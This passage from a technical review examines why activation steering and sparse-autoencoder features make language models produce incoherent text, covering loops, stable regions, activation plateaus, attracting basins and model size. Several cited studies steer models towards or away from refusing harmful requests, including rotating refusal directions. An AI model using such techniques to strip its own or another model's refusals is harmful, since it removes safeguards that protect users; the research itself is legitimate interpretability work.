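They also generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each one showed the concept. The results mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve, but for some layers and concepts, a hyphen or full stop became the most likely next token over a range of strengths. The text then degenerated and the concept became less frequent, before recovering at higher strengths in some cases. The theory doesn't predict this, because tokens outside the target concept should be getting less likely at those strengths.

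At least one of these dips was partly a measurement error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the early peak before the dip came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had wrongly counted as evil. Under its original instructions, any related word counted, even in a sentence that made no sense, so incoherent text could score high for the concept. Stricter instructions removed much of the peak.

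### From averaged directions to SAE features

All of these tests used difference-of-means vectors. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave SAE directions to future work, so their experiments don't directly show how a sparse feature behaves.

The proof that the prompt loses its influence still applies, because it works for almost any nonzero vector, however a researcher finds it. In the simplified model, any direction changes each logit by a fixed amount per unit of α, so the rise and fall of probabilities and the α² loss also occur with a decoder direction. But the tokens that direction favours may have nothing to do with the feature's label. For a difference of means, the link between tokens and label follows from how the vector is built and from the assumptions about the data.

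SAE directions might do less damage. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds a steering direction from the few features that differ most between texts with and without a behaviour, and argues that this direction should be less mixed up with unrelated properties than a difference of means. This is a reasonable expectation, but the paper offers it as motivation for the method, not as a measured result.

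*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) compares how often SAE features fire in steered text and in a target set of texts, then builds a steering vector that reduces the difference. Comparing a model's output with ordinary text in the same way can show when the model is drifting away from ordinary language. Morise also made brief, local changes to activations while the model read a fixed text, and found structured responses in later layers. Because the text was fixed, these responses could not have come from odd tokens the model had generated.

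### How one odd token affects the rest

In normal generation, any odd token the model produces becomes part of its input. Suppose an unmodified model has a 0.001 chance at each step of producing a token that derails the text. If the steps are independent, the chance of generating 100 tokens without such an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If an intervention raises the chance of an error per step to 0.01, this falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

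The change would be hard to notice at any one step, because good tokens still have 99 per cent of the probability. A rise of only about 2.3 in the logits of the bad tokens relative to the others is enough to cause it. This is one way an intervention that looks harmless in a single prediction can make a paragraph incoherent.

Real steps aren't independent, though, partly because some prompts are much riskier than others. Suppose the average chance of an error is still 0.01 per step, but it is 0.001 for nine prompts in ten and 0.091 for the tenth. About 81 per cent of 100-token texts would then have no errors, compared with 37 per cent if every prompt had the same risk. The average error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how many texts will fail.

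Another reason is that one error makes further errors more likely. During training, a language model predicts each token from real text, but during generation it continues its own. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) describes how a wrong token gives the model an input unlike its training data, which makes the next prediction less reliable. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found that exposure bias makes errors accumulate, which leads to poor text. They also argue that perplexity, a standard measure based on the loss, fails to capture this accumulation.

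*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), by contrast, found that the mismatch caused a limited loss of quality, which did not grow as the preceding text got longer. The models seemed able to recover from distorted text. If that is generally true, one odd token often does little harm, and multiplying probabilities over 100 steps overstates the danger.

Both studies concern models without interventions. Recovery may be harder for a steered model, because the vector that caused the first error is still applied at the next step. This could be tested by giving the incoherent text to the unmodified model and letting it continue. If the model recovered, the continuing intervention would be the more likely cause of the incoherence, whereas further incoherent output would show that the text alone is enough to sustain the problem.

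### Why loops keep going

Repetition is the clearest case of text that keeps a problem going. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) manually repeated sentences in a model's context and found that almost every repetition made the next one more likely. In a loop that the model had generated itself, the word "located" also became more likely with almost every cycle.

The effect also occurs in larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that ten repetitions made a sentence much more likely in every model it tested, across a range of sizes. Even one repeated token was enough to start the process. The effect is weaker for sentences made of random tokens, which suggests that word salad is less likely to keep repeating than a natural phrase such as Magee's "I was so angry".

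Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of leaving a loop after the first cycle. If that chance stays the same, only about 11 per cent of loops last for ten cycles. If it halves with each cycle, about 65 per cent do, and by then the chance of leaving is close to zero. An intervention therefore only has to start a loop, because the model's normal response to repeated text can keep it going. Starting one is probably easiest in a model like GPT-2 Small, which sometimes loops without any intervention.

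Training on ordinary text can teach a model this response. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that training data contain a lot of repetitive text, and cites work on neurons that become more active with each repetition. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that the reinforcement is strong when the software always picks the most likely token and weaker when it samples at random.

SAEs also find features related to repetition. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one that recurs in different SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. It is active on about 20 per cent of tokens, and most strongly on series of dates, chapter numbers, repeated phrases and records of chess games. It is active too often to be only a sign of malfunction.

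Yao and colleagues tested whether such features cause repetition. They looked for layers that favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson" after a string of Jacks, then strengthened features in those layers to 1.5 to 2 times their original level. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, some features increased repetition while others did not at the same coefficient. Turning off the repetition features reduced it. Some contrast was expected, because Yao and colleagues chose these features for the repetition they produced. Still, the results show that strengthening a feature this much doesn't always cause loops, and that a loop can be the specific effect of a feature rather than a sign of general damage.

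A model can also loop without a special feature. *Watch a Language Model Think*, a blog post, describes GPT-2 Small repeating "vida de la" after a line of musical notes, without any intervention. Four SAE features were active in turn, each on one token of the pattern. One feature's strength was 35.8, 46.6 and then 43.3 over three cycles, with no sign of fading. The post concludes that the cycle of features explains the repetition. But features that respond to particular words would cycle whenever those words repeat, so the cycle may be a result of the loop rather than its cause.

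### Features tied to single tokens

Some features may be especially likely to start a loop. Bhalla and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs learn too many features for particular tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, and too few for topics. They train a fifth of the features in their alternative, the temporal SAE, to have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens. Those features can't represent single words, but one could represent plant biology, because its strength can stay similar throughout a passage about photosynthesis.

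The researchers compared steering with temporal and ordinary SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 30 features, including vaccines, court citations and cold temperatures, at a range of strengths. They added the SAE's error back after each edit, so missing reconstruction error can't explain the results. Llama 3.3 70B graded each output for the presence of the concept and for coherence. The temporal features gave a better combination of concept presence and coherence, and they worked over a wider range of strengths. The ordinary features often had no effect at low strengths and made the model repeat tokens at high ones.

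In one example, the model repeated the number 25 when the researchers strongly increased an ordinary SAE's medical feature. When they increased the corresponding temporal feature instead, it described a 42-year-old smoker's chest scan. Temporal features could still cause some repetition. At high strength, one for books led the model to invent two titles, and the second just added "as Things" to the first.

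Bhalla and colleagues suggest that strengthening a token-level feature overrides the model's next-token prediction, while strengthening a topic feature changes what the text is about. This fits the formula for p_α(z). If a direction raises the logit of one token far more than any other, that token gets most of the probability at a fairly low α. The text can stay varied up to a higher α if the direction raises the logits of many related words by similar amounts.

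The comparison is imperfect because the researchers matched features across SAEs only approximately, using their descriptions. They also used the same list of strengths for every feature, without adjusting for how strongly each one normally activates, so a strength that was moderate for one feature could have been extreme for its counterpart.

Bhalla and colleagues mention another possible explanation. Steering keeps a feature active at every position, which is closer to normal for a feature that already stays active through whole passages. The experiment can't separate the effect of this persistence from the effect of representing topics rather than tokens, because the temporal SAE's training encourages both.

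## Why some shifts are absorbed and others are not

In the simplified model of steering, the added vector acts directly on the logits, so every shift changes the output. In a real transformer, later layers process the shifted activation first, and they often remove most of the effect of a small shift. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls a part of activation space where this happens a "stable region". Moving an activation within a stable region hardly changes the output, but a small step across the boundary changes it a lot.

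Stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a network, which researchers had studied earlier. A network made only of linear maps and ReLUs behaves as one linear function as long as the same ReLUs stay at zero. The inputs that share such a pattern form one linear piece, called a polytope. On a path between two dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues typically found a single jump in the output, while hundreds or thousands of gates (units that switch on and off much like ReLUs) changed sign. This is an undercount, because they compared only the two ends of the path and looked only at the last layer. Crossing from one linear piece to the next is therefore a poor predictor of whether the output will jump.

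### Mixing two prompts

The experiment uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. One prompt is "The house at the end of the street was very", after which the model's top prediction is "quiet". The other ends in "was in", and the top prediction is "a". Janiak and colleagues run both prompts and save the last token's activation after the first layer. Call these activations A and B. They then run the first prompt again, but replace A with the mixture

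A + t (B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. For each mixture, they measure how far the last layer's activation has moved from its value in the unmodified run. Dividing by the distance at t = 1 makes every curve end at 1.

For dissimilar pairs like this one, the curve is flat at first, jumps sharply, and is flat again at the end. The gap between the logits of the top two predictions follows much the same curve, so the model's prediction also changes at the jump. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve is close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a region. That is plausible, but it requires the total change to be small, which the rescaled curves can't show.

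The flat ends and the jump also appeared in the median curve for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They were sharper in the larger models. The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and sharpened during training, so models learn stable regions rather than getting them from the transformer design alone. When the researchers mixed activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the jump was smoother but still clear. Most SAE interventions are at a middle layer, so fewer layers remain to absorb the change than in the first-layer experiments.

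Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They don't explain the exception, which matters because Bhalla and colleagues, among others, use Gemma for steering experiments. A later study did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using a different method, so the exception may depend on the version of Gemma or on the method.

### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2 Small

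*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) had described the flat stretches two months earlier and called them activation plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel took the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 Small and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and pattern of variation as real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

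Forty degrees is a large turn. Louapre's Eiffel Tower model produced gibberish on one prompt at about 36 degrees. But Louapre steered every token along a feature's direction and read whole answers, while Heimersheim and Mendel changed one token in a random direction and looked at one prediction.

Part of the flat start comes from using KL divergence. In the simplified model of steering, the loss grows with α², so its curve starts flat even though there are no later layers to absorb anything. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that KL curves for GPT-2 Small looked like steps even when they changed the activation at the last layer, right before the logits. They preferred to measure how far the last layer's activation moved, and on this measure the supposed plateau is a gentle slope. Using KL can't explain everything,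 though. Heimersheim reported that the difference between real and random activations disappeared for changes made near the end of the model, which suggests that later layers produce it.

Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus from a theory about overlapping features. If features overlap, each active one adds a little false strength to others, and later layers need some way to suppress this noise. A random vector would look like the same noise because it spreads its length over many features. A reader named Lawrence objected in a comment that any model that predicts well should have plateaus, whether or not its features overlap, because similar inputs usually call for similar outputs. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a good model should be stable but not how its layers achieve it. The objection still holds against using plateaus as evidence for the theory.

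The theory also predicts that the output is more sensitive to shifts in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards an artificial one. But both moves subtract part of the original activation, which tends to change the output more. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions without that subtraction, the difference between real and artificial directions almost vanished. Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result.

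Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAE decoder directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, using features that were not active in the text. All of them changed the output more than a random vector with an equal chance of pointing in any direction. But they weren't reliably more disruptive than random vectors that matched the variation of real activations. That result depended on the SAE, and directions from SAEs with fewer active features per token had larger effects.

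### Activations built from SAE features

Steering with a feature produces an activation that the model did not compute from text, so it matters whether plateaus surround artificial activations too. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations entirely from SAE features at layer 1 of GPT-2 Small. To make "baseline" activations, they took a real activation and replaced each active feature with another that was active about equally often, keeping the original feature's strength. For "structured" activations, they also tried to reproduce the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

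They first moved real activations towards these targets in steps of length 0.5 and recorded when the last layer's activation was changing fastest. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs for each target. The relative sizes are based on an activation length of 56, which the paper gives as typical. The last column compares each distribution with the one for real targets, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

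| Target | Mean step of fastest change | Relative size r | Difference from real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Baseline | 49.6 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Random, matched variation | 52.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation isn't just an arbitrary collection of features, and that the relations between them matter. However, the structured targets were also closer to the starting points than the baseline targets were. When the researchers measured progress as a share of the distance to the target, structured targets differed from real activations by 0.22 and baseline targets by 0.27. Features chosen at random had a slightly smaller difference than either, at 0.19, although the researchers state the opposite in the paper's text. The evidence that structure matters is therefore weaker than the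 table suggests.

A second experiment started from the artificial activations and moved towards random ones, counting the steps until the last layer's activation had moved by 20. Real activations took the most steps, structured activations took about as many as random points, and baseline activations took the fewest. SAE reconstruction error accounted for little of the difference.

This second result is more relevant to steering. It suggests that an activation assembled from SAE features is less protected against further disturbance than a real one. An activation with one added feature still contains everything the model computed, so it should lose less of that protection, but Giglemiani and colleagues didn't test this.

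### The angle that breaks a plateau

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used better controls to re-examine whether features are special. If later layers suppress noise but let features through, a push along one feature should have more effect than an equally large push split between two features.

For each of 30 short pieces of web text, they took the last token's activation at layer 2 and rotated it towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed. At each angle, they measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum movement produced by the direction with the weaker effect, so both directions were certain to reach it.

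They then tested mixtures of the two directions. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions and θ the angle for a mixture. The number m sets the proportions, from 0 degrees for only the first direction to 90 degrees for only the second. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(sin θ cos m / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin m / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

If p is 2, mixtures break the plateau as easily as pure directions, after allowing for how sensitive each direction is. If p is larger, mixtures need a bigger turn. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula becomes

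sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin θ₁,

which makes it easy to see what a value of p means in practice. The last column of the table uses this formula to give the increase in sin θ that an even mixture needs. All the results are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE feature | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
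| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

Contrastive directions are differences of means between prompts that differ in only one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that strongly affect later layers. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. The random-difference directions are the strictest control, because the researchers built them like the contrastive ones but from randomly paired texts with no shared concept.

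The pattern is clear, but the effect is small. If a pure contrastive direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an even mixture of two such directions breaks it at about 21.3 degrees. The contrastive result held up well, with mean p between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models from different families and many changes to the method, including adding a vector without keeping the length fixed. The SAE result is narrower because it comes from one SAE for one model, and the 33 features were the most active in a sample of text. A rare feature like Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature could behave differently.

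The effect may be small partly because the directions are imperfect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a small artificial network whose true features they knew, and p was between 3 and 3.4. When they used directions only roughly aligned with the true features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. In Gemma, gradually turning contrastive directions towards random ones also lowered p, from about 2.4 to 2.0. But they also mention preliminary searches that found directions with high p that didn't behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.

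They also acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Models may have learned a general robustness unrelated to overlapping features, or later layers may bring unusual activations back into the normal range without treating any fixed direction as special.

### Attracting basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue for something closer to this last explanation in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. In their account, natural text produces activations in "attracting basins", regions where the model's layers bring nearby activations closer together, relative to the surrounding space. Heimersheim co-wrote all the plateau studies described above, so these results are a useful independent check from researchers at the company Goodfire and several universities.

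To find basins, researchers drew a circle through an activation, passed the points on it through one or more layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. Slow movement indicates a basin, and a peak in speed indicates a barrier. The researchers compared natural activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with several kinds of artificial ones. The most realistic artificial activations had the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

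A barrier usually separated two natural activations on the circle drawn through them, while two artificial activations generally shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished the two kinds of pair with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.984, depending on the model, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Artificial activations also tended to shrink in layers where natural ones grow, then behaved more normally after further layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually correcting them.

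An activation can therefore have ordinary statistics and still be unlike anything the model computes from text. But some of these tests removed all context except the beginning-of-text token, because the correction seems to come mainly from the feed-forward layers. Those tests are weaker evidence about steering at every position, where attention carries the same shift forward from many earlier tokens.

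The researchers next looked at steering in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where refusals and ordinary answers occupied different basins. When they moved only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer, and its later tokens tended to stay in that basin without further steering. This is only one example, but it shows how a change at a single token can affect a whole answer without making it incoherent.

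They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between the average activations for each language. Their adaptive method sets the steering strength separately for each token so that the activation lands at the bottom of the next basin. The table shows results on 10,000 tokens of web text, with the most likely next token always selected. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither language.

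| How the strength is chosen | Chinese | Non-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method produces about 3 percentage points more Chinese tokens than the best fixed strength, a statistically significant but modest gain. Most of the improvement over the plain difference comes from tuning the fixed strength. The result supports the idea that a vector can overshoot or undershoot a basin, at least for a change as distinct as switching languages.

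The circles and most of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's tests keep an activation's length fixed. Ordinary steering changes both length and direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) separates these effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Changing direction raised the language-modelling loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing length, which supports the focus on angles. But changing length did more damage to subject-verb agreement, and models with other designs behaved differently. Studies that hold length fixed could therefore miss some grammatical damage.

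### From changed predictions to incoherent text

These experiments show when a shift changes the model's internal state or its next prediction, but none of them measures when generated text becomes incoherent. Finlayson and colleagues' language test doesn't measure this either, because a model that repeated one Chinese character forever would get a perfect score. Louapre found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct almost always produced gibberish when steered at every position with a strength of 20. Finlayson and colleagues' proposal that a model's layers all but guarantee a coherent continuation under almost any input therefore can't hold for steering this strong at every position.

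A shift that stays on a plateau can still be harmful. Suppose again that steering raises the chance of a derailing token from 0.001 to 0.01 per step and leaves the other tokens in the same proportions. The KL divergence is only about 0.007. Heimersheim and Mendel used a divergence of 0.5 to mark the end of a plateau in one of their tests, so this shift would be far below that threshold. Yet if the steps are independent, it would derail most 100-token texts.

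Leaving a plateau can also be harmless. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give sample continuations from Gemma-2-9B for the prompt "The other day I met someone who". When its activations were turned 30 degrees towards poverty, the model wrote in fluent English about a man with no money for food. Louapre's best steering strength turned the activations by almost the same angle, but fluency was poor. The models and layers differ, and a few samples can't show how fluent the output usually is, but incoherence seems unlikely to begin at a single critical angle.

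Where the activation ends up may matter more than whether it crosses a boundary. A chat model's activations normally enter the refusal basin whenever the model refuses a request, and its refusals are fluent. A shift into a region the model normally uses can therefore change the answer without making it incoherent.

This works only if the new region fits the text so far. In the experiment by Janiak and colleagues, replacing A entirely with B makes the model predict "a", as it should after "was in". But the visible text still ends in "very", so the result would read "The house at the end of the street was very a". The sentence is broken even though every activation in this example is one the model computes from ordinary text. Features tied to single tokens could often cause this kind of error.

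A model can also produce incoherent text while its activations are ordinary if it gets stuck in a loop. GPT-2 Small sometimes loops without any intervention, so all its activations during such a loop are natural. An intervention could start a similar loop and leave the model in a state it sometimes reaches by itself.

A large α can instead move the activation to a point that no text would produce. As α grows, the activation's direction approaches that of the added vector, whereas real activations combine many features in particular ways. Giglemiani and colleagues found weaker plateaus around their artificial activations, which suggests that the model would then be worse at absorbing further disturbances, such as odd tokens it has generated. This seems more likely to produce word salad than a stable loop, but that is a conjecture.

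Researchers could test whether leaving the natural basins causes word salad by steering at increasing strengths. At each strength, they would score the text for coherence and check whether the activations still resemble natural ones, for which they could use Finlayson and colleagues' measurements of barriers and growth in length. If the hypothesis is right, coherence should fall at the strength where the activations stop looking natural, even if the model's predictions changed much earlier. If the text becomes incoherent while the activations still look natural, the cause is more likely a poor fit with the context or a loop.

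## Whether small models are more fragile than large ones

Small models might be more fragile than large ones, meaning that a change of smaller relative size makes their output incoherent, for four reasons. They have fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap more. They have fewer layers in which to correct a change. Their predictions are less certain and so easier to change, and they may recover less well after producing a bad token. All four reasons are plausible, but the evidence from comparing small and large models is hard to interpret because the models differ in more than size.

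### Fewer dimensions and more overlap

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. For two random directions in d dimensions, we can choose the axes so that one direction lies along an axis, and the overlap is then one coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical overlap is 1/√d.

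The table applies this to GPT-2 Small and five larger models, using dimensions and layer counts from Janiak and colleagues and *Steering off Course* (2025).

| Model | Dimensions | Layers | Typical random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 12 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 896 | 24 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 28 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.016 |
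| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 0.011 |

Qwen2-7B has about 14 times as many parameters as Qwen2-0.5B, but random directions in its activation space overlap only half as much. If n features point in random directions in a d-dimensional space, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to about n/d. If both Qwen2 models had the same number of features, this total would be four times as large in the smaller one. But a larger model probably represents more features, and if n grows in proportion to d, the total doesn't change.

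Learned features also need not behave like random directions. Two features that rarely occur in the same text can point in similar directions with little interference, while features that often occur together interfere unless they are nearly at right angles. Features with related meanings may also point in similar directions. In *Steering small models using sparse auto-encoder features*, Wybitul and Gilligan compared a direction for masculine as opposed to feminine text with the 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Only a few features overlapped strongly with it, and most of those concerned men or women. This kind of overlap might change a story's protagonist without making its sentences less coherent.

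In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then moved the steered activations in different directions without changing their length or their alignment with the steered concept. Moves in random directions raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) least, and moves along the directions in which activations vary most raised it most. The 1/√d formula therefore leaves out the kind of overlap that probably causes most of the damage.

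### Fewer later layers

A change at the middle layer of GPT-2 Small passes through about 6 remaining layers, compared with about 40 in Llama 3 70B. If later layers absorb small shifts, a deeper model has more layers that can do so.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, suggest something similar. They steered Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests, and recorded how much the models' multiple-choice answers changed. The effect was smaller in larger models. They suspect that the additional computation after the intervention "drowns out" the vector, and they summarise the peak effect y for a model with x billion parameters as

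y = 0.081 + 2.4 exp(−0.42 x).

This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model (32 layers), 0.09 for 13B (40 layers) and 0.08 for 70B (80 layers). Almost all of the drop comes between 7B and 13B. If later layers were responsible, we would expect a large drop between 13B and 70B, where the number of layers doubles. However, the curve has three adjustable numbers and describes only three models, so its shape isn't strong evidence either way. A weaker effect on multiple-choice answers also doesn't show that a model's text would stay coherent for longer.

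Aparin and Gaintseva's main experiments suggest that larger models can be more fragile. They intervened three-quarters of the way through each model, which left 4 later layers in Llama 3.2 1B and 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. They also matched the final angle between the activation and the concept direction, which makes the comparison much fairer than matching raw coefficients. At large angles, perplexity rose by a larger proportion in the 70B model than in the 1B model.

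The measure may exaggerate the damage to the better model, though. If steering raises one model's perplexity from 5 to 100 and another's from 20 to 100, the first increase is twentyfold and the second fivefold, even though both models end up equally bad. Perplexity on existing text also doesn't show whether the models would write incoherently. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that additional later layers reliably protect a model.

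### Less certain predictions

Suppose a small model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 40 and 30 per cent, while a large model gives the same tokens 80 and 5 per cent. The difference between the two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is 0.29 in the small model and 2.77 in the large one. An intervention that raises the second token's logit by 1 relative to the first changes the small model's top prediction but not the large model's.

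Coherence depends more on the total probability of tokens that don't fit than on which token is most likely. Changing the most likely token often does no harm, because the original token and its replacement may both fit. For example, "quiet" and "old" would both be fine after "The house at the end of the street was very". Suppose the total probability of tokens that don't fit is 2 per cent in the small model and 0.5 per cent in the large one, and that steering raises the logits of all these tokens by 2 relative to the rest. Their total probability becomes about 13 per cent in the small model and 3.6 per cent in the large one. The small model's text would become incoherent much sooner, even though the intervention changed the logits by the same amount in both.

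This makes the premise more convincing, but it means some of the small model's apparent fragility comes from how badly it writes without steering. Researchers should therefore compare each steered model with its own unsteered output.

### Recovery from a bad start

The most relevant evidence on recovery comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026). They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while strengthening an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model graded the answers and looked for explicit corrections.

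Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of about 4,900 trials. The other four models did so in less than 1 per cent of trials, and no model did so in 7,892 trials without steering. In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B began answering a probability question by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation.

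These models differ in more than size. Gemma 2 27B also stayed below 1 per cent, despite having over ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. The researchers steered the 70B model 41 per cent of the way through its layers, and three of the other four at about 60 per cent. They say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also counted only explicit corrections, so they would have missed cases where a model returned to the topic without one.

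Recovering from an irrelevant topic may also be easier than recovering from incoherent text, because the model still has readable sentences to work with. At higher strengths, the 70B model's output degraded into repetition too, despite a repetition penalty during generation.

A further test separated the effect of the damaged text from the effect of continued steering. When an unsteered model continued a response that had begun off topic, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those attempts succeeded. The steered model tried in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases and succeeded in about half of them. Continued steering therefore seems to interfere with recovery.

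### Sharper boundaries in larger models

Janiak and colleagues mixed the activations of two prompts and found a clearer effect of size, although they measured single predictions instead of generated text. The boundaries between stable regions were sharper in larger models, and the median steepest slope of the curves increased with size in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families.

Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so the number of layers can't explain a difference between them. Training also matters, as OLMo-1B's curves stopped sharpening earlier in training than OLMo-7B's.

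Sharper boundaries could make larger models either more or less fragile, though this is an inference that Janiak and colleagues did not test. Suppose one model's output changes steadily between two prompts, while another's changes all at once at the halfway point. After 30 per cent of the distance, the first model shows 30 per cent of the total change and the second shows none. After 60 per cent, the first shows 60 per cent and the second shows all of it. The model with the sharp boundary is therefore more stable under small shifts but changes more abruptly under larger ones.

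We also can't infer how far away a boundary is from how steep it is. Janiak and colleagues mention that the median curve could become sharper because existing boundaries sharpen or because the model develops more regions. If larger models have more regions in the same space, each region would tend to be smaller, and a shorter step could leave it. They also saw less difference between similar and dissimilar prompts in the larger Qwen2 models. They suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts, which would fit with smaller regions.

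### Angular Steering

The most direct evidence that small models become incoherent more easily comes from *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025). Vu and Nguyen tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a plane containing a direction for refusal, then rotated the part of each activation that lay in that plane to a chosen angle. They did this before every attention and feed-forward step, and tested angles at 10-degree intervals around the full circle.

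The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Llama's output contained refusal phrases in various languages and Qwen's mainly in Chinese, though the prompts were in English.

Vu and Nguyen also measured the perplexity of each model's steered text under the unsteered model. Perplexity was unstable for both 3B models. Qwen's was well above normal over more than half of the circle. Llama's stayed closer to normal even though its text was often incoherent, so perplexity alone can miss some of the damage.

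A gentler version of the method rotated only the activations that already pointed towards refusal. It brought perplexity closer to normal, but Qwen2.5 3B still lost accuracy on a set of benchmarks when rotated between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute the small models' problems to "feature interference", in which a model with limited capacity mixes several features together in the steering plane, but they didn't test this explanation.

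The same angle also doesn't guarantee the same relative size. If the part of the activation in the plane is s times as long as the whole activation, turning it by an angle Δ makes a change of relative size

r = 2 s sin(Δ/2).

Rotating an activation by 90 degrees within a plane moves it by 42% of its length if the plane contains a 30% share of that length, and by 21% if the share is 15%. A random plane would typically contain a share of √(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions, so the share is larger in models with fewer dimensions. The same angle may therefore have changed the 3B models' activations more, although the refusal plane isn't random and its share could vary in other ways.

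The number of layers doesn't explain the results either. Qwen2.5 3B became incoherent even though it has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28. But Vu and Nguyen intervened twice in every layer, so they changed the 3B model in 72 places and the 7B model in 56.

### Why equal strengths aren't comparable

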